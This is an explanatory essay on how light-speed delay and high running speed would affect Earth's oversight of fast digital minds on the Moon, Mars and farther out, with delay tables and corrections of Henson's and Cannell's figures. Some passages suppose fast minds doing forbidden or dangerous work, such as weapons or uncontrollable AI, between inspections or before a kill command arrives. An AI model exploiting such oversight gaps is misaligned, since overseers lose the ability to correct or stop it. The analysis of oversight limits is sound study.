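# Light-speed delay and subjective time for fast-running minds far from Earth

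## What are fast-running digital minds, and why would Earth want to oversee them at a distance?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. No fast-running digital mind exists yet. If one did, its owners could move it to faster hardware, and on fast enough hardware it would experience days or years while a radio signal crossed the solar system. If a government on Earth wanted some control over such minds on the Moon, Mars or farther out, its orders could travel no faster than light. They would seem very late to the minds receiving them, even if they arrived on schedule by Earth's clocks.

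There are no such minds to observe, so the evidence is indirect. Physics determines the delays, and computer security gives a fair idea of what people can establish about a machine they cannot touch. Spacecraft operators, isolated crews and colonial officials have all worked across long delays, though always at human speed. The rest is published argument, much of it in blog posts and one long book by an economist.

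### Minds that run as software

Engineers might copy a digital mind from a person or build one from scratch. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes copying a mind by scanning a brain, loading the result into a computer, and perhaps enhancing it. A digital mind made by scanning and simulating a particular human brain is called an emulation, or "em" for short. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) defines an em as a computing device that mimics the patterns of signals in one particular human brain closely enough to have the same mental habits and style as that human. Hanson assumes that this can work and does not try to show it. The idea is attractive because nobody would have to understand how a brain produces thought, only reproduce its parts and connections. But without that understanding, on Hanson's assumptions, nobody could usefully reorganise an em beyond a small set of tweaks, so ems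 would stay recognisably human.

The other way to make a digital mind is to build it without scanning a person. In 2016 Hanson assumed that AI of this sort would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. AI has since advanced much faster than that, and no human has been emulated, so the first fast digital minds may well have no human original. Signal delay would be the same either way, but forecasts of what the minds would want could change greatly, because most of Hanson's predictions about ems depend on their having human temperaments.

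A digital mind can be copied because a running program is, at any instant, a very long list of numbers in memory, together with the rules for getting to the next list. Writing the same numbers into a second machine and starting it produces a second mind, with the same memories up to that moment and different experiences afterwards. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. Copies can also be transmitted as data, so a population on a distant computer could grow as fast as someone installed hardware there, without passengers leaving Earth.

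A program's steps have a fixed order but no fixed pace, so the same program on a processor twice as fast passes through the same states in half the time. A mind run this way would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. A biological brain can't be sped up like this because biology sets how quickly its neurons signal. Brains also do many things at once, which suggests that engineers could speed up an emulation by spreading it over more processors. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation stays roughly proportional to its speed over a range that extends at least a million times above and below the human rate. On that estimate, running one emulation at a thousand times human speed would cost about as much as running a thousand at human speed. It is unclear how much of this range minds far from Earth could use, since power and cooling are harder to get there.

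The speedup, written *s*, is the number of seconds of experience or thought that a mind has for each second of clock time. A human has *s* = 1. Hanson's "kilo-em" has *s* = 1,000 and a "milli-em" has *s* = 0.001. Subjective time is the time that passes for the mind itself, and it equals clock time multiplied by *s*. So at *s* = 1,000:

1 Earth day × 1,000 = 1,000 days of experience, or about 2.7 years.

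While a human supervisor slept for eight hours, kilo-ems would experience eleven months. A milli-em runs slower than a human, so a year on Earth would feel to it like less than nine hours.

A fast mind completes more mental steps per second than a slow one. Clocks beside the two minds still agree, so relativity is not involved. The definition includes both "experience" and "thought" because nobody has settled whether software can feel anything. An AI that does a month's planning in 45 minutes has outpaced its supervisor whether or not it felt anything while planning. A single value of *s* fits an emulation better than a mind of some other design, because everything in an emulated brain speeds up together. Another kind of AI might be a million times faster than a person at one kind of thinking and only ten times faster at another, so its speedup would depend on the task.

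### Why an authority on Earth would want reach

One reason for oversight is to limit copying. Hanson argues that once employers can duplicate a good worker at will, competition drives almost all wages down to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities. He accepts that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent this, but adds that it would need strong surveillance, which he thinks would be hard to manage. He also judges that "one em one vote" works badly. A faction could duplicate its own supporters the week before an election. A limit on copying would have to apply everywhere, because if it covered only Earth, anyone who wanted more copies could make them on the Moon.

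Earth might also oversee the minds to protect them. Most ems in Hanson's account fear "mind-theft", in which someone takes a copy and runs it without consent, because it could lead to torture, slavery and the exposure of secrets. He doubts that slavery would be profitable, because free ems would already work for little more than their keep. That seems right, but it applies only to thieves who want money, not to those who want a victim's secrets or are simply cruel. High speed makes the harm worse and inspection weaker. At *s* = 1,000, weekly inspections would be nineteen subjective years apart. All of this assumes that digital minds can suffer, which neither physics nor computer security can determine.

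Another worry is that fast minds could pursue dangerous projects, such as designing weapons or AI systems that nobody can control. This worry is inferred from the arithmetic. Hanson suggests that very fast individuals or small teams might spend their whole subjective lifetimes on a single software system. Fifty years of work at *s* = 1,000 takes eighteen days, so a career-long project would fit between two monthly inspections. But only thinking speeds up. Chemical reactions and rocket burns take as long as before, and to a kilo-em even a journey across a city seems very slow. The danger therefore lies mostly in information, such as code, designs and plans, which a distant group could also send back to Earth at the speed of light.

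A more mundane reason for oversight is legal, and it is the only one that already applies to real hardware. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes countries responsible for damage that their space objects cause. In Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, the space lawyer Gregory Radisic points out that under the treaty the United States remains internationally responsible for the activities of SpaceX, a private company. A government responsible for a computer in orbit has reason to want to know what the computer is doing. The treaty does not cover how a state should treat digital minds running on that computer.

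Having reasons to oversee these minds would not by itself entitle Earth to everything it wanted. If the minds are enough like people to need protection from abuse, they presumably also have views on who protects them and how.

An authority with any of these aims would have three main tools:

- Remote attestation is a method by which a computer sends signed evidence of what software it is running, which a checker on Earth can compare with what the computer is supposed to run.
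- A kill switch is any means by which an outside authority can stop a computer or the minds on it.
- Day-to-day supervision is a repeating loop in which a report goes to Earth, someone on Earth decides, and a command goes back.

In their simplest forms, all three depend on messages between Earth and the distant machine, so light-speed delay affects each of them, though not equally.

### Computing beyond Earth in late 2026

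Companies have begun to put AI hardware in space, nearly all of it near Earth. *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite carrying four of its own AI chips on 1 October 2026. Google built the satellite with the satellite company Planet Labs under the name Project Suncatcher. It will stay in low Earth orbit, within a couple of thousand kilometres of the ground, for about a year of experiments to test how the chips cope with launch vibration, radiation and extreme temperatures. Because a vacuum carries no heat away, the satellite relies on heat pipes and radiators, and Google can run the chips for only fifteen minutes at a time before shutting them down to cool. On 30 October, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first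 AI response from one of these data-centre-class chips in orbit.

The largest plan is SpaceX's. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, gave the company conditional permission for up to one million satellites that would work as data centres. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the constellation, Starmind, would fly between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up and communicate mainly by laser, with radio for backup and emergencies. In its notice of the application earlier that year, the FCC (2026) quoted SpaceX describing the system as a "first step" towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power.

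Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in January that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within two or three years, but the company's licence allows a slower timetable. SpaceX has until November 2033 to have one satellite working, until November 2035 to have 100,000, and until November 2038 to have half a million. CircleID gives November 2040 as the deadline for the full constellation of a million, while Newsweek notes that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch them all.

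This arrangement already includes some oversight. SpaceX must report twice a year, and according to Newsweek the reports must include the number of satellites deployed, the number that communicated with Earth and the number removed from operation. A regulator would learn from those figures how many machines there were, but not what was running on them.

Other companies have also filed plans. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, proposed 51,600 satellites in March 2026, and the start-up Starcloud has applied for up to 88,000. Chinese state media have described plans for AI data centres in space over the next five years. These filings and announcements are a poor guide to how much anyone will launch. Launch costs, the weight of the solar arrays and radiation errors in the chips are all obstacles.

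Starcloud also plans to go farther, by putting an AI computing payload in orbit around the Moon. Boyle (2026) describes the payload as a prototype data centre in *Firefly will give Starcloud's AI data center a ride to lunar orbit*. It will travel on Firefly Aerospace's Elytra orbiter, as part of a mission that will also land a spacecraft on the Moon. Firefly is aiming for a launch no earlier than 2028, a date that Schnautz (2026) repeated in November in *Firefly Aerospace Adds QASCOM as Commercial Customer on Elytra*.

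Darth Sahara (2026) gives the fullest account of the experiment, in Russian, in *Starcloud отправит ИИ-модуль на лунную орбиту на борту космического аппарата Firefly Aerospace*. Elytra will first serve as a radio relay for the lander. After the lander's main mission ends, Starcloud's module will process data from the orbiter's vision system on board and send the results to Earth. Darth Sahara stresses that this is a technology demonstration, not a working lunar data centre. In 2025, Starcloud ran a similar test in low Earth orbit, training a small language model on a single Nvidia chip.

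Light takes two to three thousandths of a second to cover the 500 to 1,002 kilometres up to a Starmind satellite, which even a kilo-em would experience as a wait of only a few seconds. The Moon is a little over one light-second away. Nobody is known to be running digital minds of this kind on any of this hardware, and a satellite that has to rest its chips every quarter of an hour would be poorly suited to running them. The projects do show that companies want to move computing off the planet and that governments have started to license it.

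### Who raised the problem

Three writers considered how delay would affect fast minds well before there was any hardware to discuss. Keith Henson, a veteran of the space settlement movement, concluded in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (2012) that minds running a million times faster than ours would crowd into clusters a few hundred metres across, rather than spread out around a star, so that they could talk without long pauses. Jacob Cannell's LessWrong post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* explored how distances seem longer to faster minds, and one reader took him to be saying that such a civilisation would be too impatient to explore the stars. In *Henson On Ems*, Robin Hanson found most of Henson's figures reasonable on Henson's assumptions, but did not accept that ems (emulated minds) would all run as fast as they could or that a two-second lag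 in conversation would determine the size of a society.

In Hanson's book, most ems live in a few dense cities, and travel is so slow by their standards that it greatly discourages going into space. If he is right, the populations far from Earth might be small and consist largely of minds that someone else decided to send.

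## How long does a signal take when a mind runs a thousand or a million times faster?

The least possible wait for an answer depends only on distance and speedup. A message to a machine at distance *d* takes *d*/*c* to arrive, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. An immediate reply takes just as long to come back, so by the clock the round trip lasts 2*d*/*c*. Multiplying that by the mind's speedup, *s*, gives

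subjective delay = *s* × 2*d*/*c*

The Moon is on average 384,400 kilometres away, so a question and its answer take at least 2.56 seconds. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed experiences that as about 43 minutes, and one running at a million times human speed experiences it as about 30 days. The formula assumes that the mind keeps running at the same speed while it waits, though it might choose not to. It also ignores the planets' motion while the signal is in flight, but that changes the clock time by seconds at most.

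| Where the machine is | *s* = 1 | *s* = 100 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit (1,000 km up) | 0.0067 seconds | 0.67 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 1.9 hours |
| Moon | 2.56 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Mars, nearest | 6.2 minutes | 10 hours | 4.3 days | 11.8 years |
| Mars, farthest | 45 minutes | 3.1 days | 31 days | 85 years |
| Jupiter | 65 to 108 minutes | 4.5 to 7.5 days | 45 to 75 days | 124 to 205 years |
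| Neptune | 8.0 to 8.7 hours | 33 to 36 days | 332 to 362 days | 910 to 991 years |
| One light-day | 2 days | 200 days | 5.5 years | 5,500 years |

NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet* gives Mars's closest distance to Earth as 55.7 million kilometres. At its farthest, about 401 million kilometres, a signal takes about 22 minutes each way. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the same delay in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*. NASA's *Neptune Fact Sheet* lists Neptune's distance from Earth as between 4,306 and 4,687 million kilometres. The last row is included because a working machine, Voyager 1, is now that far away. NASA calculated that the spacecraft, launched in 1977, would be exactly one light-day, or 25.9 billion kilometres, from Earth on 18 November 2026.

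This is ordinary physics, and nobody has found a way around it. Some readers of Keith Henson's *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* proposed using quantum entanglement, in which measurements on two separated particles give matching results. Others correctly replied that measuring one particle has no effect that a person holding the other could detect, so entanglement can't carry a message.

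These waits are long only for the fast mind. If a person on Earth asks a kilo-em on the Moon for an analysis that takes it a subjective year, the person gets the answer in under nine hours, including 2.56 seconds of signal travel. If the kilo-em asks the person something that takes a day to look up, it waits nearly three subjective years.

### What delays of this length do to supervision

A mind on the Moon running at 1,000 times human speed would experience almost the same worst-case delay as a human on Mars, 43 minutes compared with 45. NASA's studies of what would happen to human crews on Mars are therefore useful here.

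Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, reviewed emergencies on Apollo and the International Space Station to see which of mission control's tasks would have failed with a longer delay. At Apollo's round-trip delay of about three seconds, the crew has to do the piloting. Somewhere between five and ten seconds, controllers start to lose the ability to catch crew mistakes as they happen. At one to five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone, and at around ten minutes, nearly all moment-to-moment decisions move from mission control to the spacecraft. Only the three-second figure is based on crewed missions, and Parisi and colleagues describe the others as notional.

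If the same thresholds hold in subjective time, a kilo-em's round-trip signal delay passes the ten-minute threshold at 90,000 kilometres, less than a quarter of the way to the Moon. Even with a satellite 1,000 kilometres up, the delay would be long enough for controllers to begin missing mistakes.

How much a signal delay matters depends on what has gone wrong. In 2013 a pump in one of the space station's two main cooling loops shut itself down. Controllers restarted it, and took half an hour to realise that the loop was still too cold. The full repair took twelve days of round-the-clock work and then a spacewalk. Parisi and colleagues argue that a crew of four on the way to Mars would have to handle the first hours of such a failure mostly by themselves. A group of kilo-ems on the Moon could get help from Earth, because their pump would fail at the same pace as anyone else's and a signal's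 round trip would take under three seconds of that half hour.

Writing a program speeds up along with the minds doing it. If the kilo-ems start one that Earth has forbidden, they get 43 subjective minutes of work done before even an instant objection could reach them. The subjective figures in the table are therefore the right ones for supervising what fast minds think, write and decide, while the first column is a better guide for valves, rockets and drills.

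### Why real links are slower

The table gives minimum delays, and working links are slower. Parisi and colleagues expect round trips of 5 to 14 seconds for NASA's coming Artemis missions to the Moon, because delays have grown inside the Deep Space Network, the set of large antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft. A NASA laboratory study, *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, used 4 to 12 seconds as the likely one-way delay, or 8 to 24 seconds for the round trip. Across both ranges, a kilo-em on the Moon would wait between 83 minutes and nearly seven hours of subjective time for a reply from Earth. Engineers could presumably cut most of this delay if they had a reason to, since Apollo round trips took about three seconds, but they couldn't go below the 2.56 seconds light needs to travel there and back.

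Mars has a further problem. It is farthest from Earth when it's on the opposite side of the Sun, and then the Sun gets in the way. This happens about every 26 months. How long the interruption lasts depends on how near the Sun's disc a signal can pass before charged particles garble it. McBrayer and colleagues worked out the averages for the alignments between 2034 and 2049:

- about 3 days, if the link works to within one degree of the Sun;
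- about 12 days, if it fails at two degrees;
- about 67 days, if it fails at ten.

They assumed two degrees. Twelve days of silence would be 32 years for a kilo-em, and the table's 31 days doesn't apply during that time because there is no link. A relay spacecraft sharing Earth's orbit, a sixth of the way round from Earth, could pass signals around the Sun. It would add roughly five minutes to each leg, so the kilo-em would wait about 38 days for its answer.

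These are all waits for the first word of a reply. How much data can follow it is a separate limit.

### How close fast minds must be to talk

The same formula, turned round, gives the greatest distance at which two minds can hold a conversation. If *t* is the longest subjective round trip they will put up with, then

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2*s*

so ten times the speed means a tenth of the distance. The difficulty is in choosing *t*.

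Hanson thinks ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality as long as the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time, and concludes that kilo-ems need to be within 15 kilometres of each other. Light covers 15 kilometres and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em would experience as a tenth of a second, about the fastest a person can react. This strict standard makes sense for people who want to interrupt each other, shake hands or play table tennis.

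Henson based his limit on telephone calls. He took two subjective seconds as the longest tolerable round-trip delay. At human speed, that lets two speakers be up to 300,000 kilometres apart, most of the way to the Moon. At a million times human speed, they can be at most 300 metres apart.

Hanson's standard gives 15 metres at a million times human speed, and Henson's gives 300 kilometres at a thousand times. Nearly all of the gap comes from the difference in speed. The remaining factor of twenty is the ratio between the subjective delays they allow, two seconds for Henson and a tenth of a second for Hanson. Apollo crews and Houston talked with a delay of about three seconds, so Henson's limit is at least bearable for humans at human speed. Nobody can say what sped-up minds would tolerate. By either standard, though, a kilo-em on a satellite 500 kilometres up is too far away for easy conversation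 with a kilo-em on the ground.

Henson then estimated how many minds could live within talking distance. He pictured a hollow sphere 300 metres across, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling, with about 28 million minds the size of a coffee cup packed one layer deep over its surface. Because the minds cover a surface, every tenfold increase in speed cuts their number by a factor of a hundred, and at a hundred million times human speed only 2,800 would fit. These figures depend heavily on the size of each mind, an estimate Henson took from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, and on the single layer, which Henson assumed to keep the sums simple. The rate at which the number falls with speed is more reliable, since it follows from the geometry.

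Financial markets show the same pressure on a small scale. Trading programs aren't minds, but they decide quickly enough for a couple of kilometres to cost money. Henson quotes the technologist Kevin Slavin on high-frequency trading firms that were hollowing out buildings in Lower Manhattan to get their computers close to the point where the internet's main cables enter the city. Slavin described rivals farther downtown as eight microseconds behind, which is the time light takes to travel about 2.4 kilometres.

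### Errors in the published figures

Several of the numbers in circulation are wrong. Henson says a mind running at a million times human speed would wait two months for an answer from the Moon, but the correct figure is 30 days. His figure of three days for a round trip to the other side of the Earth is also about twice too long. He says light circles the planet in 2/15 of a second, and a million times that is a day and a half. He may have doubled two figures that already included the return trip. Three days is still a fair estimate for the real internet, where messages between distant points take longer than light would.

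Henson makes a larger error about a computer on the far side of Earth's orbit, whose reply he says would take 2,169 subjective years. Light takes about eight minutes and 20 seconds to get from the Sun to Earth (Greenwood, 2026, *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*). The far side of the orbit is twice that distance from Earth, so a round trip takes 33 minutes, or 63 years to a mind running a million times faster. For the reply to take as long as Henson says, the computer would have to be more than twice as far away as Neptune.

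This error affects Henson's argument. He remarks that two thousand years seems a long response time for a single polity, and few states have lasted nearly that long. The correct figure, sixty-three years, is within a human lifetime. That is still far too slow for running a government together, but a loose federation or a shared church might survive it. His figure of 20 million years for a spacecraft ten light-years away is correct, so his objection fully holds there.

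Henson reposted the essay to a mailing list in January 2024 with the same numbers. Resch (2024), in *Upload/Download*, called it a beautiful piece of writing and didn't question the numbers. Earlier in the same exchange, Resch had estimated that sending a text message to the other side of the world would take hours for a mind running a million times faster. That is correct, since the one-way delay would be about 18 subjective hours.

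Jacob Cannell, in *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, keeps the mind's clock fixed and slows down light instead, dividing *c* by the speedup *s*. At a million times human speed, light covers 300 metres per subjective second, roughly the speed of an airliner. At a billion times, Cannell gives 300 centimetres per subjective second, which he compares to a slow walk, but the correct figure is 30 centimetres.

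The same error affects his next figure. Cannell imagines such a mind running on a 100-gigahertz processor and says light moves 3 centimetres per clock tick, but the true distance is 3 millimetres. He infers that the core of the mind would have to fit inside a desktop computer's case. With the right number, a signal would need a subjective second or more to cross the case, so a mind that thinks as a unit would have to be smaller still. This strengthens his conclusion that speed forces minds to be compact. One reader caught a different mistake in an early version, which said a billion-fold mind would experience 30,000 years each second instead of about 30. Cannell corrected that mistake but left the wrong figure for the speed of light.

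### Light time and decision time

So far the answer has come back at once. In practice, someone on Earth has to read the report and make up their mind. The control loop runs from the report, through the decision, to the arrival of the command, and if the decision takes a time *D* by the clock, then

subjective loop = *s* × (2*d*/*c* + *D*)

Suppose *D* is one hour, which would be quick for anything that needs a meeting. A kilo-em on the Moon waits about 42 subjective days for its instructions. Light travel accounts for 43 minutes of that, and the hour on Earth accounts for the rest. For a kilo-em on Mars, when the planet is farthest from Earth, the wait is 73 days, of which 31 are light travel.

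The light delay and the decision time both carry the same factor *s*, so their ratio is the same however fast the minds run. If the decision takes an hour, the light delay is longer only when the round trip takes more than an hour, which happens beyond 540 million kilometres, about 3.6 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Mars is always closer to Earth than that, and Jupiter is always farther away.

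An hour is also much less than spacecraft teams now take to make a decision. Kivrak, a student who has kept the planning notes for NASA's Perseverance rover, says a planning day lasts about six hours, and other people still have to send the plan to the rover afterward. A kilo-em would experience those six hours as 250 days. If a decision took that long, the light delay would exceed the decision time only somewhere beyond Uranus.

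Most of the remaining delay in the Mars command loop comes from scheduling. In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) studied how the team behind the older Curiosity rover spent its days. Curiosity typically gets its commands once each Martian morning, then sends data home through orbiting relays that pass overhead three to five times in a Martian day, or sol. The last pass whose data reaches Earth before the next planning shift is called the decisional pass. The planners have to schedule all the observations they need for the next plan before that pass. Afterwards, they must keep the rover from doing anything that would make the data useless, such as driving away from a rock it has just photographed.

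Days on Mars are about 40 minutes longer than days on Earth, so the two drift in and out of step. When the decisional data arrives late in the Earth day, the team either works through the night or sends its plan a day later. The rover meanwhile has a "restricted sol", in which it may do only things that won't spoil the next decision. So although light takes at most 45 minutes of the loop, the whole loop lasts a full sol (2.8 years for a kilo-em) when the plan goes out on time, and about two sols when it goes out a day late.

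The Perseverance rover gives some idea of how much waiting for people on Earth can slow a machine down. It usually steers itself, but for two months in 2024 the terrain was too difficult for its navigation software, so people on Earth planned each drive. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35 of those drives averaged 43 metres per sol, against 130 metres for drives in which the rover steered itself. Some of that difference must come from the terrain, since people took over where it was worst. But the rover covers roughly 100 metres an hour in either mode, so 43 metres is less than half an hour of driving. The planners sent it only as far as they could see was safe, and then it had to stop until they had new pictures.

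At Voyager's distance, the signal delay is longer than the planning time. On the day that Voyager 1 was due to reach one light-day from Earth, NASA announced that the spacecraft was sending a radio signal with no data in it. Foust (2026), in *Light-day journey*, quotes the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, as saying that a command takes 24 hours to go up and the result takes 24 hours to come down, so diagnosing anything takes two days. Six hours of planning would add little to that. A kilo-em on board would experience each exchange of messages as five and a half years, not counting the time people on Earth spent thinking about its problem.

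Light delay also becomes important if Earth decides much faster. Suppose the overseer on Earth is itself a digital mind running at 1,000 times human speed, and it too thinks for an hour by its own reckoning. Then *D* is 3.6 seconds, and the lunar loop shrinks from 42 days to an hour and three quarters, over 40 per cent of which is light delay. The distance beyond which light delay dominates also falls a thousandfold, to 540,000 kilometres, not far beyond the Moon. Faster decisions can never shorten the loop below the figures in the table, which for a kilo-em on Mars range from four days to a month.

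This changes who does the overseeing. If a human wants to make the final call on each decision, *D* goes back to an hour.

### Speed without distance

A human overseer would fall behind a fast-running mind even in the same room. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes a passage from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which someone drops a teacup in front of a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. The mind watches the cup sink towards the carpet for several hours, with enough time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is an overestimate, because a cup dropped from a metre up lands in less than half a second, which is about an hour and a quarter at that speed. That would still be enough time for the order and a short nap.

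A person next to a machine full of kilo-ems would have the same trouble. Human reaction time is around a fifth of a second, which is more than three minutes to a kilo-em and over two days to a mind running a million times faster than a human. Saying "stop" takes perhaps half a second, which adds another eight minutes for the kilo-em. A one-minute explanation of what the kilo-ems had done wrong would last 17 hours for them. As with conversation across space, the delay is too long for the fast minds, but here it comes from the human, so a better cable wouldn't help.

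Slower institutions fall behind by much more. A court that ruled in a month would be remarkably fast by human standards, but the kilo-ems in the case would experience the wait as 82 years. In that time, a group of emulations might change its leaders, its habits and most of its opinions about the dispute. Moving the judge from the next building to Neptune would add only about a year to the wait.

If a human supervisor takes an hour over each decision, moving the lunar kilo-ems' computer to the next room on Earth would cut 43 minutes from a loop of 42 subjective days. Leaving the computer on the Moon and slowing the minds to 100 times human speed would cut more than five weeks.

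## How fast could minds far from Earth run, and would they choose to?

The thousandfold speedup in the delay table deserves the most attention. The million-times column comes from comparing neurons with chips, but today's chips have clock speeds too low to reach it. Those clock speeds might allow a speedup close to a thousandfold, which is also the speed at which Hanson expects most ems to work. Power is scarce far from the Sun, so most minds there may not have enough to run even that fast.

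### The argument for a million

Neurons are much slower than computer chips. Henson puts the brain's equivalent clock rate at about 200 steps a second (200 Hz) and points out that a 200 MHz chip, which is not a fast one, ticks a million times faster. Jacob Cannell gets the same ratio by comparing a neuron that takes about 1,000 steps a second with a chip that ticks about a billion times a second. Both assume that a chip can do in one tick everything a neuron does in one step.

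Hanson gives a higher estimate in *Scales*, a chapter of his book. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in one and a half trillionths of a second, about ten billion times faster. If a program needed 10,000 of those switching times to work out whether a neuron should fire, and handled all the neurons in parallel, the emulation would run about a million times faster than the brain. Signals also travel faster in circuits. Nerve fibres carry them at 0.5 to 120 metres a second and circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. Hanson adds that the fastest circuits would be worth using only if energy and cooling were cheap enough.

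### Why a thousand is easier to defend

This estimate is flawed because a computer's tick is much longer than one transistor's switching time. In each tick, a signal has to pass through many transistors in turn. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026), a paper on simulating networks of neurons, uses chips that tick 1.85 billion times a second. At that rate, Hanson's 10,000 steps per firing would give a speedup of 3,700.

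Simulators also update each neuron far more often than it fires. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations that update each neuron at least once every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. At human speed, a 1.85-gigahertz chip completes 185,000 clock ticks per update. At a thousand times human speed it completes 185, and at a million times, less than a fifth of one. Extra processors wouldn't help, because each update can't begin until the last one has finished. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would need much faster circuits or a way of emulating neurons in fewer, longer steps.

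Moving data is another bottleneck. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Much of their work went into getting the neurons' signals from node to node. The average message was only 357 bytes long and, sent on its own, would use about 4 per cent of a network link's capacity, so their software bundles messages together.

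The 100 trillion synapses, or connections between neurons, also take up a lot of computer memory. The software saves space by regenerating synapses from a formula whenever it needs them. This works for a generic brain, but an emulation of a particular person would have to store each synapse, because the synapses presumably hold the person's memories.

Light speed limits the size of a fast mind too. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals across a 15-centimetre brain in a little over a millisecond. If signals in a machine travel at half the speed of light, a kilo-em's hardware could be about 190 metres across before signals took longer to cross it, in the em's subjective time, than they take to cross a brain. At a million times human speed, the limit is 19 centimetres. Henson's coffee-cup minds would fit, but each would draw 20 kilowatts, about as much as ten fan heaters. LineShine's network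 takes 1.07 microseconds to pass a message one hop. That would feel like a millisecond to a kilo-em, about the normal delay in a brain, and like a full second to a mind running at a million times human speed.

It is also unclear how much computing a mind needs. A report published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. It gave a chance of under 10 per cent that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer performs about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. That is enough raw arithmetic to run one mind at 400 times human speed on the lower figure, or at 1/2,500 of human speed on the higher one.

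### How fast brain simulations run now

No one has emulated a person, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that everyone who works specifically on brain emulation would fit in one workshop room. But neuroscientists simulate pieces of brain, and they measure a simulation's speed as clock time divided by simulated time. For a working emulation, *s* would be one over that ratio.

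GeekWire reported in November 2025 that the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese collaborators had used Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Simulating one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), so the simulation's *s* was about 0.03. The researchers modelled each neuron in unusual detail, as a branching tree of interacting parts.

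Smaller and simpler simulations run faster. Senk and colleagues reviewed competing efforts to speed up a model of the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex, which has around 100,000 neurons. In 2014, simulating one second of the circuit's activity took several minutes. A purpose-built machine reached real time in 2019, and in 2023 a cluster of 35 programmable chips ran the model twenty times faster than real time. The circuit has only about a millionth of a human brain's neurons, however. One simulator saved memory by generating connections as it ran, and Senk and colleagues warn that simulators that take such shortcuts may be unable to represent learning.

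The fastest systems are neuromorphic chips, whose circuits physically imitate neurons. In BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University, the voltage on a capacitor rises and falls as it would across a nerve cell's membrane, but about 1,000 times faster. The circuit needs no updates from a program, so the limit on clock ticks doesn't apply. But one chip has only 512 neurons, and nobody knows how to put a person's mind on such hardware. The capacitors also largely fix the speed, so a mind on a chip like this could not easily slow itself down to wait for a message.

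### Fast output is not fast experience

Language models are the closest thing to fast digital minds that people use today. They produce text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that its GPT-5.6 Sol model could produce up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard rate. People speak at around 150 words a minute and type at perhaps 40, so the model's top rate is about 225 times as fast as speech and over 800 times as fast as typing. In October, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) described a similar mode for a newer model, up to eight times as fast as its standard one.

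The chip company Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens a second for each user, about 5,000 times as fast as speech, but with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Memory traffic is also the main obstacle here, because ordinary chips have to repeatedly fetch the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Taalas avoids this by building the weights into the transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). This design suits a model that has finished training better than a mind that has to keep learning.

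None of these figures is a value of *s*. A person who sits quietly for an hour produces no words but still experiences an hour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in at least a billion, so a person's output is a poor measure of what goes on inside them. A printer produces text faster than any novelist without thinking. A higher token rate is also not evidence that a language model experiences anything.

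A model's work can also speed up less than its text output. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol's fast mode by Cerebras, which makes the chips behind it. The model finished a set of professional tasks 5.6 times faster than in standard mode. If it was generating text 14 times faster throughout, then about 12 per cent of the original time must have gone to things that didn't speed up, such as running tools. Even with instant text, the work would have gone less than nine times faster. For someone overseeing a machine like this, the amount of work done between two inspections is a better guide than its token rate.

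### What speed would minds pay for?

Henson expects people to run as fast as their hardware allows, because quick thinking attracts mates. Hanson replied in *Henson On Ems* that ems don't reproduce through sex, and that running a million times faster should cost a million times more, which most of them might not be able to afford. Hanson's cost argument seems decisive unless fast computing becomes almost free.

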